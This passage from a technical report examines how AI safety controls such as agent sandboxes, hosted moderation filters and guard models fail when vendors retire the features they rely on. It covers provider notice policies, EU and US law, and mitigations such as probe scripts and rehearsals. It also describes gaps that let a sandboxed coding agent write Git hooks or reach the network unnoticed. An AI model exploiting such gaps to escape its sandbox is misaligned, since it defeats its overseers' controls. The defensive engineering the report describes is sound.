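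If a tenth of withdrawals affect both controls, the shared cause adds 10% × 5% = 0.5% a year to the risk of losing both in the same year. The risk from separate withdrawals falls slightly, to 0.2%, because fewer withdrawals are separate. The total is about 0.7%, mostly from the shared cause.

| | Chance per year of having no working control | Average days per year without one |
|---|---|---|
| One control | 5% | 9.1 |
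| Two, fully independent | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| Two, with a tenth of withdrawals shared | 0.7% | 1.1 |

The shared cause matters even more in the last column. If the team loses the two controls separately, it is already working on a replacement for the first when it loses the second, so the gap averages a quarter of a year. If it loses both at once, the gap is the full half-year.

Replacing a control twice as fast would reduce the team's chance of losing both only from 0.7% to 0.6% a year, but it would roughly halve the time without protection.

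The figure of one tenth is a guess, and it is far too low for some pairs. On 11 December 2026 OpenAI will shut down six models, including GPT-5 and o3. A monitor that runs on o3 with GPT-5 as its backup will lose both that day. Pairing models from two companies is better, but a government order or a change in the law could still affect both.

### Where a constant rate misleads

Owners tend to withdraw features in batches. Apple and Kubernetes removed theirs in major releases. Google closed an unusual number of products in late 2011 and 2012, after Larry Page became chief executive and promised to concentrate on fewer products. A 5% yearly rate averages about 1.2% every three months, but the risk for a macOS feature is probably close to zero in January and much higher in September. Checks are therefore most useful on the test versions that come before a major release.

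Withdrawing features in batches makes a backup less useful, but it makes a control that needs five features more durable than the formula suggests, because the withdrawals happen on fewer occasions. If all five features were always withdrawn together, the control's chance of lasting three years would be 86% instead of 47%. The true figure for most controls should be somewhere between the two.

The team should also update the rate when there is news. A deprecation notice without a date is a reason to raise it, and the owner's past behaviour is the best guide to by how much. Once the owner sets a shutdown date, the team should plan around it.

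The largest omission is unannounced changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) looked for them by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared each model's probabilities for the first token of its reply over time and found 37 likely changes. Models hosted by Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes a year each, and those hosted by Chutes averaged 0.8.

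The test can detect a single step of extra training, and it also reacts to new hardware, so many of the changes it detects would not affect a filter. It works only on models that return logprobs, so it can't be used on many of the newer models that filters and monitors use.

Even so, rare harmful changes could add up. If a model changes silently once a year and one change in 20 spoils the control's thresholds, that adds 5 percentage points to the yearly failure rate. In the five-feature example, doubling every feature's rate would cut the control's chance of lasting three years from 47% to 22%.

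A count of closures would miss silent changes to features that remain available. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has continuously offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 but has changed the underlying model. It would count as one long-lived feature in a survival analysis. All nine model providers they studied offer dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one described in its safety tests. A team that wants to include silent changes in its estimate therefore has to measure them itself, by regularly running the same saved examples through the control.

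## What must owners do under their own policies and the law?

Owners mostly decide for themselves how much warning to give before they withdraw a feature. AI and cloud companies publish notice periods for their models, but their contracts offer customers little compensation. Some EU laws require customers to plan for losing a supplier, and others help customers leave one, but none of these laws requires a supplier to keep a particular feature indefinitely.

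### Notice before a hosted model retires

The table compares what five large providers promise about the models they offer. Microsoft's and Google's entries show their policies as of May 2026, and Amazon's covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026.

| Owner | Minimum notice | Can a customer fix the version? | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Yes, with dated names | Safety or compliance |
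| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Yes, with a name for each version | None |
| Google Cloud | None stated | Yes, but some names update automatically | None stated for models |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Yes, until retirement | Security or compliance problems |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Yes, until retirement | OpenAI's exceptions apply to GPT-6.1 Sol |

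OpenAI has not always kept to its six-month notice period. It gave only 92 days' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and lists no safety or compliance reason beside them. A thread title on the OpenAI community forum describes the shutdown as coming "without required notice". OpenAI has also given more notice than it promised, including 88 days instead of two weeks for a cybersecurity preview model.

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date when the model launches, normally 18 months in advance, so customers can know the date much earlier than 60 days ahead. But it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model it chose earlier might be out of date by then. Customers with reserved capacity may have only about 30 days to test the replacement in their own region. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions.

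Azure customers can also choose what happens on the retirement date. A standard deployment may move to the new model automatically, either by default or by the customer's choice, but it stops working if it is set to `NoAutoUpgrade`. For a safety filter, stopping is usually better than switching to an untested model, provided the application fails closed.

According to Google Cloud, Google announces a model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version. A fixed version name may not protect a filter for long, because Google sometimes sends requests for an old model to a newer one, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists another announcement of deprecations and automatic routing on 1 December 2026.

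A model can become unavailable to some customers before it retires. Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle* says that existing customers may lose access to a model that is due to retire if they don't use it for 15 days. Google blocks new access a month before retirement. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch, and it counts a new Azure subscription as a new customer even if it belongs to the same organisation. A team that keeps a second filter in reserve but never calls it could therefore lose access to it.

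These promises cover whole models, not every function a control might use. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but specifies no notice period for request settings such as temperature. It emails customers who actively use a retiring model through its own API, and tells those on other cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

### Longer notice for cloud services

Cloud companies often give more notice for their own services than for the models they host. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer uses. It makes exceptions for emergencies, risks of harm to its services, disputes over intellectual property and compliance with the law. In those cases it promises as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

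Six months' notice before retiring a model on Bedrock doesn't necessarily conflict with this promise. AWS classes other companies' models as "Third-Party Content" with separate terms, and it can retire one model while keeping Bedrock itself running. Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's own filter, seems more like a function of the service, so the 12-month promise more likely covers it. It is unclear from the contract whether changing one of the filter's categories would count as discontinuing a material function.

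Access to a model can also depend on how the customer buys it. AWS sells access to Claude Platform, which Anthropic runs, but reserves the right to end this arrangement at any time, with notice where practicable. A customer could then lose access through AWS while Anthropic still offered the same model directly.

Google has a similar policy, but it covers only the services Google lists, and Google Cloud excludes any that are not yet generally available. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* lists one software development kit module with exactly a year between deprecation and removal. Some Google contracts offer more. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* promises 12 months' notice for ordinary services and 36 for "key" ones, unless Google supplies something "materially similar". That exception could remove much of the clause's benefit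 for a safety filter, because even a similar replacement needs new thresholds and tests.

### Deprecated features in operating systems

Apple and Microsoft promise less for individual operating system features. Apple's developer licence agreement lets it modify its software at any time without notice, and its deprecation labels set no minimum period before a function is removed. Developers therefore have no right to insist that Apple keep `sandbox-exec`.

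Microsoft publishes lists of deprecated and removed Windows features, and warns that a deprecated feature may be removed in a future release. Under its Modern Lifecycle Policy, it gives at least 12 months' notice before ending support for a product that has no successor, except for free services and previews. Windows 11 comes under this policy, but the promise covers the product as a whole, not each feature. If Microsoft removed one of the functions that Codex's Windows sandbox relies on, it would still be supporting Windows, so the promise would not apply.

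### What a customer can claim

Ordinary service terms let the owner change both the service and the promises about it. AWS can amend its customer agreement by posting a new version. It promises 90 days' notice only for adverse changes to its service level agreements, which set targets for uptime and the like. It could therefore shorten the 12-month promise. It can also end its contract with any customer for any reason on 30 days' notice, even if the service continues for everyone else.

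Prices can rise before a promised period of access ends. AWS gives 30 days' notice of increases. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI could apply new prices 14 days after posting them. A team promised six months of access to a model might therefore be unable to afford its monitor after two weeks.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers terminate if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. OpenAI would email the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to leave and had to give 30 days' written notice. That is probably not enough time to test another filter. Fees were generally non-refundable, and a customer who had committed to a minimum spend might have had to pay the rest immediately, because the agreement waived that payment only when the customer left "for cause".

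If the owner breaks a promise, the contract limits what the customer can recover. AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services, apart from any service credits. A credit can cover what the customer paid while the service was down, but not the cost of harm that the missing filter would have prevented. AWS also excludes liability for lost profits and limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months.

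OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar limit on liability, based on everything the customer had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a later version still has a 12-month limit. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so the limit would be zero for a small website that used nothing else from OpenAI. The 2025 agreement made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but retiring the endpoint in an orderly way is unlikely to count as either.

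A large customer such as a bank may be able to negotiate a longer notice period or a right to continued service, while a small company usually has to accept the standard contract.

### Four EU laws

The EU laws that bear most directly on withdrawal deal with different parts of the problem.

| Law | Relevant provision | Applies from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 25(4): written agreements with suppliers to high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, after a postponement | No minimum notice or duty to keep supplying |
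| DORA | Articles 28 and 30: exit plans and contract terms | 17 January 2025 | Only financial firms |
| Data Act | Articles 23 to 31: switching cloud providers | 12 September 2025 | Helps customers leave, but doesn't make the owner stay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Article 13: support periods | 11 December 2027 | Requires security fixes, not the survival of each feature |

#### The AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and triaging emergency patients. Article 25(4) requires the provider to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

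A provider could use this agreement to ask for advance notice of changes to a filter, since it can't keep its own system compliant without knowing about them. But the article doesn't set a notice period or prevent the supplier from retiring the filter. It also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose AI models, so the volunteers behind a tool like bubblewrap wouldn't need to make such an agreement with a company that built a high-risk agent on it.

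The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give certain technical documentation to companies that build on their models, but that duty does not include a minimum notice period before they retire a model.

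#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Article 28(8) requires these firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service they use for a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move to them without disrupting their business, and test the plan sufficiently.

Article 30 also requires the contract for such a service to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves. This comes closer than anything in the other three laws to guaranteeing time to replace a control. For example, a bank that used a hosted monitor to check an AI agent's payments would need to agree with the monitor's owner on a period long enough to test a replacement. If the owner offered only standard terms with a 30-day exit, the bank would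 have to negotiate, choose another supplier or risk breaking the rules.

DORA doesn't specify how many days are adequate. Its strictest terms apply to a bank's monitor only when the service supports a critical or important function.

#### The Data Act

The Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud service. Under Article 25, the contract can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. A transition period of up to 30 days normally follows, in which the old provider must help with the move and keep the service running. If the 30-day limit is not technically feasible, the provider may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once.

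A customer who learns that a filter will shut down could use these rights to recover its data and settings. The rights probably would not keep the filter running past its shutdown date, because they are meant for customers who choose to leave a service that still exists.

Article 13 of the same law may help. When one business imposes a contract term on another, the law presumes the term is unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on whether the other business can switch to a comparable service. However, the article covers terms about access to data and data-related obligations, so the owner of a filter could argue that it doesn't apply.

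AWS has added a Data Act addendum to its terms. From 12 January 2027, the Act bars providers from charging customers for switching. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing some of the switching rules for certain older contracts, particularly those for custom-made services and those with smaller providers.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including operating systems. Under Article 13(8), manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers when the period will end. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the support duties start in December 2027.

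A support period does not require a manufacturer to keep a product's features. Even if the law had already applied in full, Apple could have dropped its ready-made sandbox profiles in macOS 27. Article 13(10) also lets a manufacturer supply fixes only for its latest version if users can upgrade for free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. A developer whose sandbox worked only on the previous version might have to choose between keeping the sandbox and getting security fixes. The developer could argue that rewriting the sandbox counts as a cost of adapting, but nobody has tested this argument in court.

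The Act generally doesn't cover a standalone hosted filter. It can cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed under its responsibility.

### California's required age signal

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires makers of operating systems to provide a safety feature that other companies can build on. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

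The law sets out the following process:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the user's age or date of birth. For a child, a parent or guardian supplies it.
2. The operating system places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. An app's developer must request the age group when the user downloads and launches the app.
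4. The operating system or app store sends the group through a software interface, without having to reveal the date of birth.
5. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age group, which can trigger duties under other laws on children's privacy and safety.

A chatbot developer could use the signal to apply a stricter filter for younger users. If Apple or Google stopped providing it in California, the company would be breaking the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. For 100,000 children, the maximum would be $250 million or $750 million, far more than most customers could recover under a cloud contract. But the penalties would go to the state, and developers can't sue under the law.

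The law does more to make the age signal available than to make it accurate. It doesn't require anyone to check an identity document, so a teenager who sets up a device alone can claim to be an adult. A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong signal. By 1 July 2027, devices that people set up before 2027 must offer a way to enter an age.

When Newsom signed the law, he asked legislators to amend it in 2026 to deal with shared family accounts and people who use several devices, so the final requirements may differ from those he signed. Courts can also block such laws, as a federal judge did in December 2025 with a Texas law on age checks in app stores, shortly before it was due to take effect. A legal requirement stops an owner from choosing to withdraw a feature, but developers then depend on legislators and courts to keep that requirement in place.

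### Sixty days' notice and a hospital chatbot

Suppose a German hospital offers patients a chatbot built by a software company. The company uses a supplier's hosted filter to block answers that contain dangerous medical advice. On 4 January 2027 the supplier announces that it will retire the filter on 5 March, 60 days later. The software company needs 90 days to choose and test a replacement, so the chatbot would have no filter for 30 days.

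Whether 60 days' notice is enough depends first on what the supplier promised. It would satisfy Anthropic's policy for a publicly released model, and Microsoft's minimum if the model had reached its scheduled retirement date. It would be shorter than OpenAI's notice periods for finished models, unless safety or compliance required a faster shutdown. On Bedrock, it would be enough for a model with a 45-day notice period but not for one with a six-month period. If the filter were a material function of an AWS service, the usual notice period would be 12 months.

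Suppose the software company pays €2,000 a month for the filter and expects to spend €70,000 on the replacement. If the supplier gave the promised notice, it would normally owe nothing towards that cost. If it didn't, a limit like AWS's would cap the claim at €24,000. The company would also have to show that the notice period was part of its contract and that the law allowed it to recover this kind of loss.

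None of the four EU laws would give the company the missing 30 days with any certainty:

- The AI Act's rules on supplier agreements will not yet apply in March 2027. Even later, they will matter only if the chatbot is high-risk, for example because it triages emergency patients. A chatbot that only gives visiting hours would not qualify.
- DORA doesn't apply because a hospital is not a financial firm.
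- The Data Act should help the company retrieve its data and move to another service, but it doesn't clearly require the supplier to postpone the closure.
- The Cyber Resilience Act's support duties won't yet apply, and it excludes medical devices that come under the EU's own device rules.

Other rules put more responsibility on the hospital than on the filter's owner. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, larger hospitals must manage risks from their suppliers and plan for disruption. National laws put those duties into effect.

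| Who owes it | What they owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's owner | The notice and service it promised, and help with switching where the Data Act applies | The software company |
| The software company | The safeguards and warnings in its contract, plus any duties as a medical device maker | Mainly the hospital |
| The hospital | Reasonable care, including not relying on a chatbot it knows is unsafe | Patients |

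The filter's owner usually has no contract with the hospital and may not know that it exists. The owner would email the retirement notice to the software company. Unless that company had agreed to pass on such notices, the hospital could first learn of the retirement when the chatbot stopped working or gave a bad answer.

A harmed patient could sue the hospital for negligence, and possibly the software company too. The revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, but it covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so an older chatbot would come under the previous rules. A claim against the filter's owner would be harder, because retiring a component on the announced date does not necessarily make it defective.

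The owner's terms may also put the medical risk on its customer. AWS states that its AI services are not meant to be used alone for clinical decisions, and makes customers liable for any such use. In the United States, OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred customers from sending protected health information without a separate healthcare addendum, and some of its services could not receive it at all. A German hospital would need to check European data protection rules instead. In either country, a replacement filter may pass its technical tests before the hospital has permission to send it patients' messages.

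If the replacement isn't ready by 5 March, the hospital can turn off the chatbot, limit it to fixed answers or have staff check its replies. The hospital would have to pay for the extra work unless its contract with the software company says otherwise.

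## How can a control be built to survive a withdrawal?

A team can't stop an owner from withdrawing a platform feature, but it can prepare to notice the withdrawal sooner and replace the control faster. All of these preparations take time, and some add software that can also fail.

### An inventory of dependencies

The cheapest step is to list what each control depends on. This is part of a list for an invented company in December 2026:

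| Control | Feature | Owner | Version | Support status | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's sandbox on Macs | `sandbox-exec` | Apple | macOS 27 | Deprecated in 2017, no end date | Linux virtual machine |
| Coding agent's sandbox on Linux | User namespaces, through bubblewrap | Ubuntu and the bubblewrap project | Ubuntu 24.04, bubblewrap 0.9.0 | Supported, but blocked until an administrator allows it | Virtual machine |
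| Chatbot's filter | Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | Supported | Qwen3Guard on a rented server |
| Judge of the chatbot's answers | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Dated version | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna, not yet tested |
| Toxicity measure | Perspective API | Google | None published | Closes on 31 December 2026 | None that gives comparable scores |

Sorting the list by owner helps find controls that could fail together. If this company lost its OpenAI account, it would lose both the chatbot's filter and the model that judges its answers.

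The last column should also record what the substitute lacks. For a security agent on macOS 27, for example, the entry should include both the new permission prompt and the fact that employees can decline it.

Apache Magpie, a toolkit for running coding agents on open-source projects, keeps part of its inventory in a machine-readable file. According to its *Secure agent setup*, the file lists the version and release date of bubblewrap and of socat, the network relay, and a script compares them with the latest releases. The file doesn't pin a version of Seatbelt, because Seatbelt comes with macOS. An inventory built from installed packages will often miss operating system features like this, although they are the hardest for a team to replace.

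A small team might need half a day to write the list and an hour a month to update it. The list won't reveal unannounced changes, or dependencies that nobody thought of.

### A layer between the policy and the feature

If a team has written its sandbox rules in Apple's profile language and Apple withdraws Seatbelt, the team has to work out what each rule was for, then write an equivalent for another system. A separation layer avoids much of this work. The team writes its policy once, in a neutral file, and the layer translates it for whichever feature enforces it.

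Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime, the package that Claude Code's sandbox uses, is a layer of this kind. A simple policy for a Linux machine could look like this:

```
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/.ssh"],
    "allowWrite": [".", "~/.claude", "~/.claude.json", "/tmp"],
    "denyWrite": ["~/.claude/settings.json"]
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["api.anthropic.com"],
    "deniedDomains": []
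  }
}
```

The command `srt claude` then starts Claude Code under these limits, using bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac. The limits apply to the whole process, including the file tools and helper programs that the built-in sandbox leaves out. If Apple replaced Seatbelt, somebody would have to rewrite the Mac part of the runtime, but teams could keep most of their policies.

The same policy still has somewhat different effects on the two systems. Even the file needs a small change for a Mac, where the temporary folder's real path is `/private/tmp`. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and the documentation of projects that use the runtime describe larger differences:

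| | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ban on writing Git hooks and similar files | Applies at the moment of writing, so it covers new repositories | Uses a list made at launch, so it misses repositories created later |
| Record of blocked actions | A structured log | None |
| What a command sees when it opens a forbidden file | A permission error | Usually a file that doesn't exist |
| Access to chosen Unix sockets | The user can list individual sockets | All sockets or none |

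The difference in the first row could matter after an unattended session. An agent on Linux could clone a repository and write a script into its hooks folder. If the developer later ran Git in that repository outside the sandbox, the script could run with the developer's full access. On a Mac, the runtime would have blocked the write. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review anything the session created.

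The second row affects monitoring. In vx, a tool that runs development tasks, *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* describes marking a task as failed on a Mac if the log contains a violation. Linux has no log to read, so a program that ignores the missing file can finish normally.

The layer is also a new dependency. Anthropic calls it a beta research preview and warns that the settings format may change. ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* listed 45 versions in the package's first six months. The layer can also contain bugs that the features underneath do not. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, early versions failed to enforce the network limits properly if the policy named no allowed domains. A user who wanted no network access could therefore have got unrestricted access. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

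The runtime's open-source licence lets a team keep and modify its own copy, but that copy would still need Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide for people building agent environments, describes Windows support as alpha and uses the runtime as its reference only for macOS and Linux.

### Virtual machines and containers

A team can depend less on the details of its computers' operating systems by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the kernel of the system it runs on, while a virtual machine has its own.

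| Approach | What it isolates | Setup effort | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Minimal to low | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| sandbox-runtime | The whole Claude Code process | Low | The same features and the runtime |
| Container | The full development environment | Medium to high | Container software and a Linux kernel |
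| Virtual machine | A full operating system | High | Virtualisation software and the processor |
| Anthropic's cloud session | A full operating system | None | Anthropic |

A team that uses a Linux virtual machine chooses the Linux version and decides when to upgrade it. A macOS update can't change how that copy of Linux enforces file permissions, but it could stop the virtual machine from starting, since virtualisation on a Mac normally relies on Apple's framework. A team that moves from Seatbelt to a local virtual machine therefore still depends on Apple, but for a different feature. A Linux server would remove the dependence on Apple, though a team that rents one would depend on a cloud company instead.

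Docker offers a small virtual machine for agents, Docker Sandboxes, for free. The main burden is usually moving tools, project files and credentials into it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises keeping third-party credentials out of the environment. A separate program can add them to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing its credentials.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two problems with running all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine. Any failure during startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that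 replaces a sandbox with a virtual machine could therefore disable another control.

### Downloadable guard models

A downloaded guard model stays available for as long as the team keeps the file and a machine that can run it. In late 2026 the best ones are roughly as accurate as much larger hosted models on ordinary content moderation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems, including hosted services. These were the most accurate at detecting harmful answers:

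| Model | Weights available to download? | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Yes | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Yes | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086, or $0.011 in batches |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Yes | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243, or $0.003 in batches |

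Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are purpose-built guards, and the others are general models that Waibl and colleagues prompted to act as guards. The small differences in detection between the two kinds were not statistically significant. The false alarm rates come from only 300 harmless examples, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The test also left out borderline requests, where a real filter makes many of its mistakes.

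*SentGuard* (2026) supports the same conclusion, using F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed harm against false alarms. Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 88.5, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.5 and 78.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 80.6, slightly below the older and smaller Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026) also puts Llama Guard 4 just below its predecessor, so newer guards aren't always better.

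The two papers also show how much a score can depend on the test. Llama Guard 3 gets 45 on a dataset called SafeRLHF in one paper and 89 in the other, although its scores on three other datasets match. The researchers probably used different examples or scored them differently. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the harmful examples in one test. A team should test guards on its own messages before choosing one.

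Hosted filters also have uneven results. In one test in *LionGuard 2* (2025), F1 scores for different kinds of harm ranged from 25 to 71 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, 25 to 66 for Azure AI Content Safety and 20 to 61 for OpenAI's moderation endpoint. On prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Waibl and colleagues found that the hosted Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks with 14.4% false alarms, while PIGuard, a downloadable detector, caught 92.1% with 0.3%.

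A team that switches filters may also have to set coarser thresholds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) had to convert the results of four hosted services to a common scale. OpenAI gives any score from 0 to 1, Azure gives whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor gives 0 to 3, and Lakera gives five verbal levels. A team that has tuned an OpenAI threshold to 0.73 can't set one that precise on Google's four-level scale.

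Running costs depend mostly on how busy the server is. Waibl and colleagues' prices for Qwen3Guard imply about $2.40 an hour for the graphics processor, but cover only the time it spends working. A million checks a month would take it 36 hours and cost $86. If the guard has to be ready day and night, the team pays about $1,750 a month. GPT-5.2 would cost $950 for the same million checks, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. At these prices, an always-on server becomes cheaper than GPT-5.2 above about 1.8 million checks a month.

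A smaller guard may be able to run on a cheaper machine. In *RealGuard*'s tests of harmful answers, the version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 79.2, and the version with 8 billion scored 81.3.

The main disadvantage is upkeep. The team has to update the server's software, watch for new attacks and decide when to replace the guard. *TRACE* (2026) lists some guards that accept new categories of harm from the user, including Nemotron Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. Qwen3Guard isn't among them, so a team using it may have to train it further to add a category. The team also depends on a cloud company or chip maker for the processor and on the developers of the software that runs the model. These dependencies are less of a problem because the team can replace them without changing the guard.

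### Testing a forbidden action

The most direct test of a sandbox is to try something it should block, as in Anthropic's `sandbox-probe` check for Claude Code. The agent has to run the test command, because commands a developer types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry without the sandbox, the developer should decline.

Apache Magpie uses a three-line check, which the agent also runs:

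```
test -r ~/.aws/credentials && echo readable
env | cut -d= -f1
curl https://example.com
```

The first line checks whether the agent can read a file of Amazon cloud credentials, without printing its contents. The second lists the names of environment variables, none of which should hold secrets. The third tries to open a website.

A good result can be misleading. The first line also prints nothing on a computer without that file, so Magpie's longer check uses a file that certainly exists. The third line fails because a Claude Code permission rule forbids `curl`, so it would fail even if the sandbox's network limits had stopped working. A separate network test should use a program that the permission rules allow.

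A team that uses sandbox-runtime can run a test automatically before every session. A simple launch script might be:

```
rm -f ./probe-inside ~/probe-outside
srt touch ./probe-inside
srt touch ~/probe-outside
if [ -e ./probe-inside ] && [ ! -e ~/probe-outside ]; then
  rm ./probe-inside
  srt claude
else
  echo "SANDBOX CHECK FAILED"
fi
```

The script starts Claude Code only if the sandbox allows writing the first file and blocks writing the second. If the script checked only the second file, the test would pass even with the runtime missing, because neither file would be created. Checking the first file also detects a missing policy. If the runtime finds no settings file, it starts anyway with strict defaults, which normally prevent writing to the project.

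This check takes seconds, so the team can run it at every start and after every update to the operating system, the agent or the runtime. Claude Code hooks run outside the sandbox, so a hook is a poor place for the check unless it explicitly calls the sandbox.

A visible warning helps when the sandbox is off. Magpie adds a status line at the bottom of the terminal that shows `[sandbox]` in green or `[NO SANDBOX]` in bold red. It also prints a red banner whenever the agent asks to run a command without the sandbox. However, the status line is based on the settings files, so it can still show `[sandbox]` when a launch option has overridden them. Testing what the system enforces requires attempting the forbidden action.

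### Pinned versions and rehearsals

Magpie pins bubblewrap and socat, and normally waits seven days before adopting a new release so that others can find faults in it first. It leaves Claude Code unpinned because each release brings the newest security fixes, but it sets a minimum version and refuses to approve anything older. Treating the tools differently is sensible, because a pin that protects against unwanted changes also delays useful ones.

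For a filter, the team should pin the model version where it can and save a set of reference inputs. Each record should include the text, score, verdict, threshold and exact model version. If the verdict on a saved input later changes, the cause must be in the filter, either a new version or randomness. Running the set several times at the start shows how much randomness to expect.

The same set is useful for testing a substitute, but comparing overall detection rates isn't enough. Two filters that each catch 190 of 200 harmful examples could each miss a different ten, so someone should read every example on which the two filters disagree.

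The team should also be careful about using a language model to write the examples, because a reference set written by one company's model could make that company's guard look better than it is. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model scored 97% on a test that included text written by another Mistral model. When they had a different model paraphrase that text, the score fell to 94%, while other models' scores hardly changed.

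A rehearsal shows whether the team can switch to a substitute filter. The team turns off the main filter for an hour at a quiet time, sends real messages to the substitute, and records what breaks and how long the switch takes. Regular rehearsals also help keep access to a hosted substitute. An hour may be too short to reveal a monthly usage limit, so the team should check for one separately.

### A migration plan for five developers

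Suppose five developers run Claude Code on Macs, inside a `sandbox-exec` profile they wrote themselves. Apple has set no end date for the command, so the team can do some of the preparation now and leave the rest until there is a clear sign of withdrawal. The estimates below assume that a developer's time costs $800 a day.

| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | | |
| 1. List the sandbox's dependencies | Half a day | $400 |
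| 2. Add the start-up check and a warning | 1 day | $800 |
| 3. Move the rules from the Apple profile to sandbox-runtime | 2 days | $1,600 |
| 4. Try one project in a ready-made virtual machine and note what breaks | 1.5 days | $1,200 |
| **When Apple sets a date, or the check fails on a test version of macOS** | | |
| 5. Build a virtual machine with the team's tools, network rules and credentials | 3 days | $2,400 |
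| 6. Have two developers use it for a week, losing a tenth of their time | 1 day | $800 |
| 7. Move all five developers | Half a day each | $2,000 |

The first four steps cost $4,000 and leave the team with a policy it can take to Linux, though the team still depends on Apple because sandbox-runtime also uses Seatbelt. The last three cost $5,200 and take eight and a half working days from start to finish. The team should have time to complete them if Apple gives a similar warning to last time, when the first report of OpenSSH's build failure came 97 days before macOS 27 was released.

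The team should also budget about two days a year ($1,600) to try the check on each summer's test version and rehearse the move to the virtual machine.

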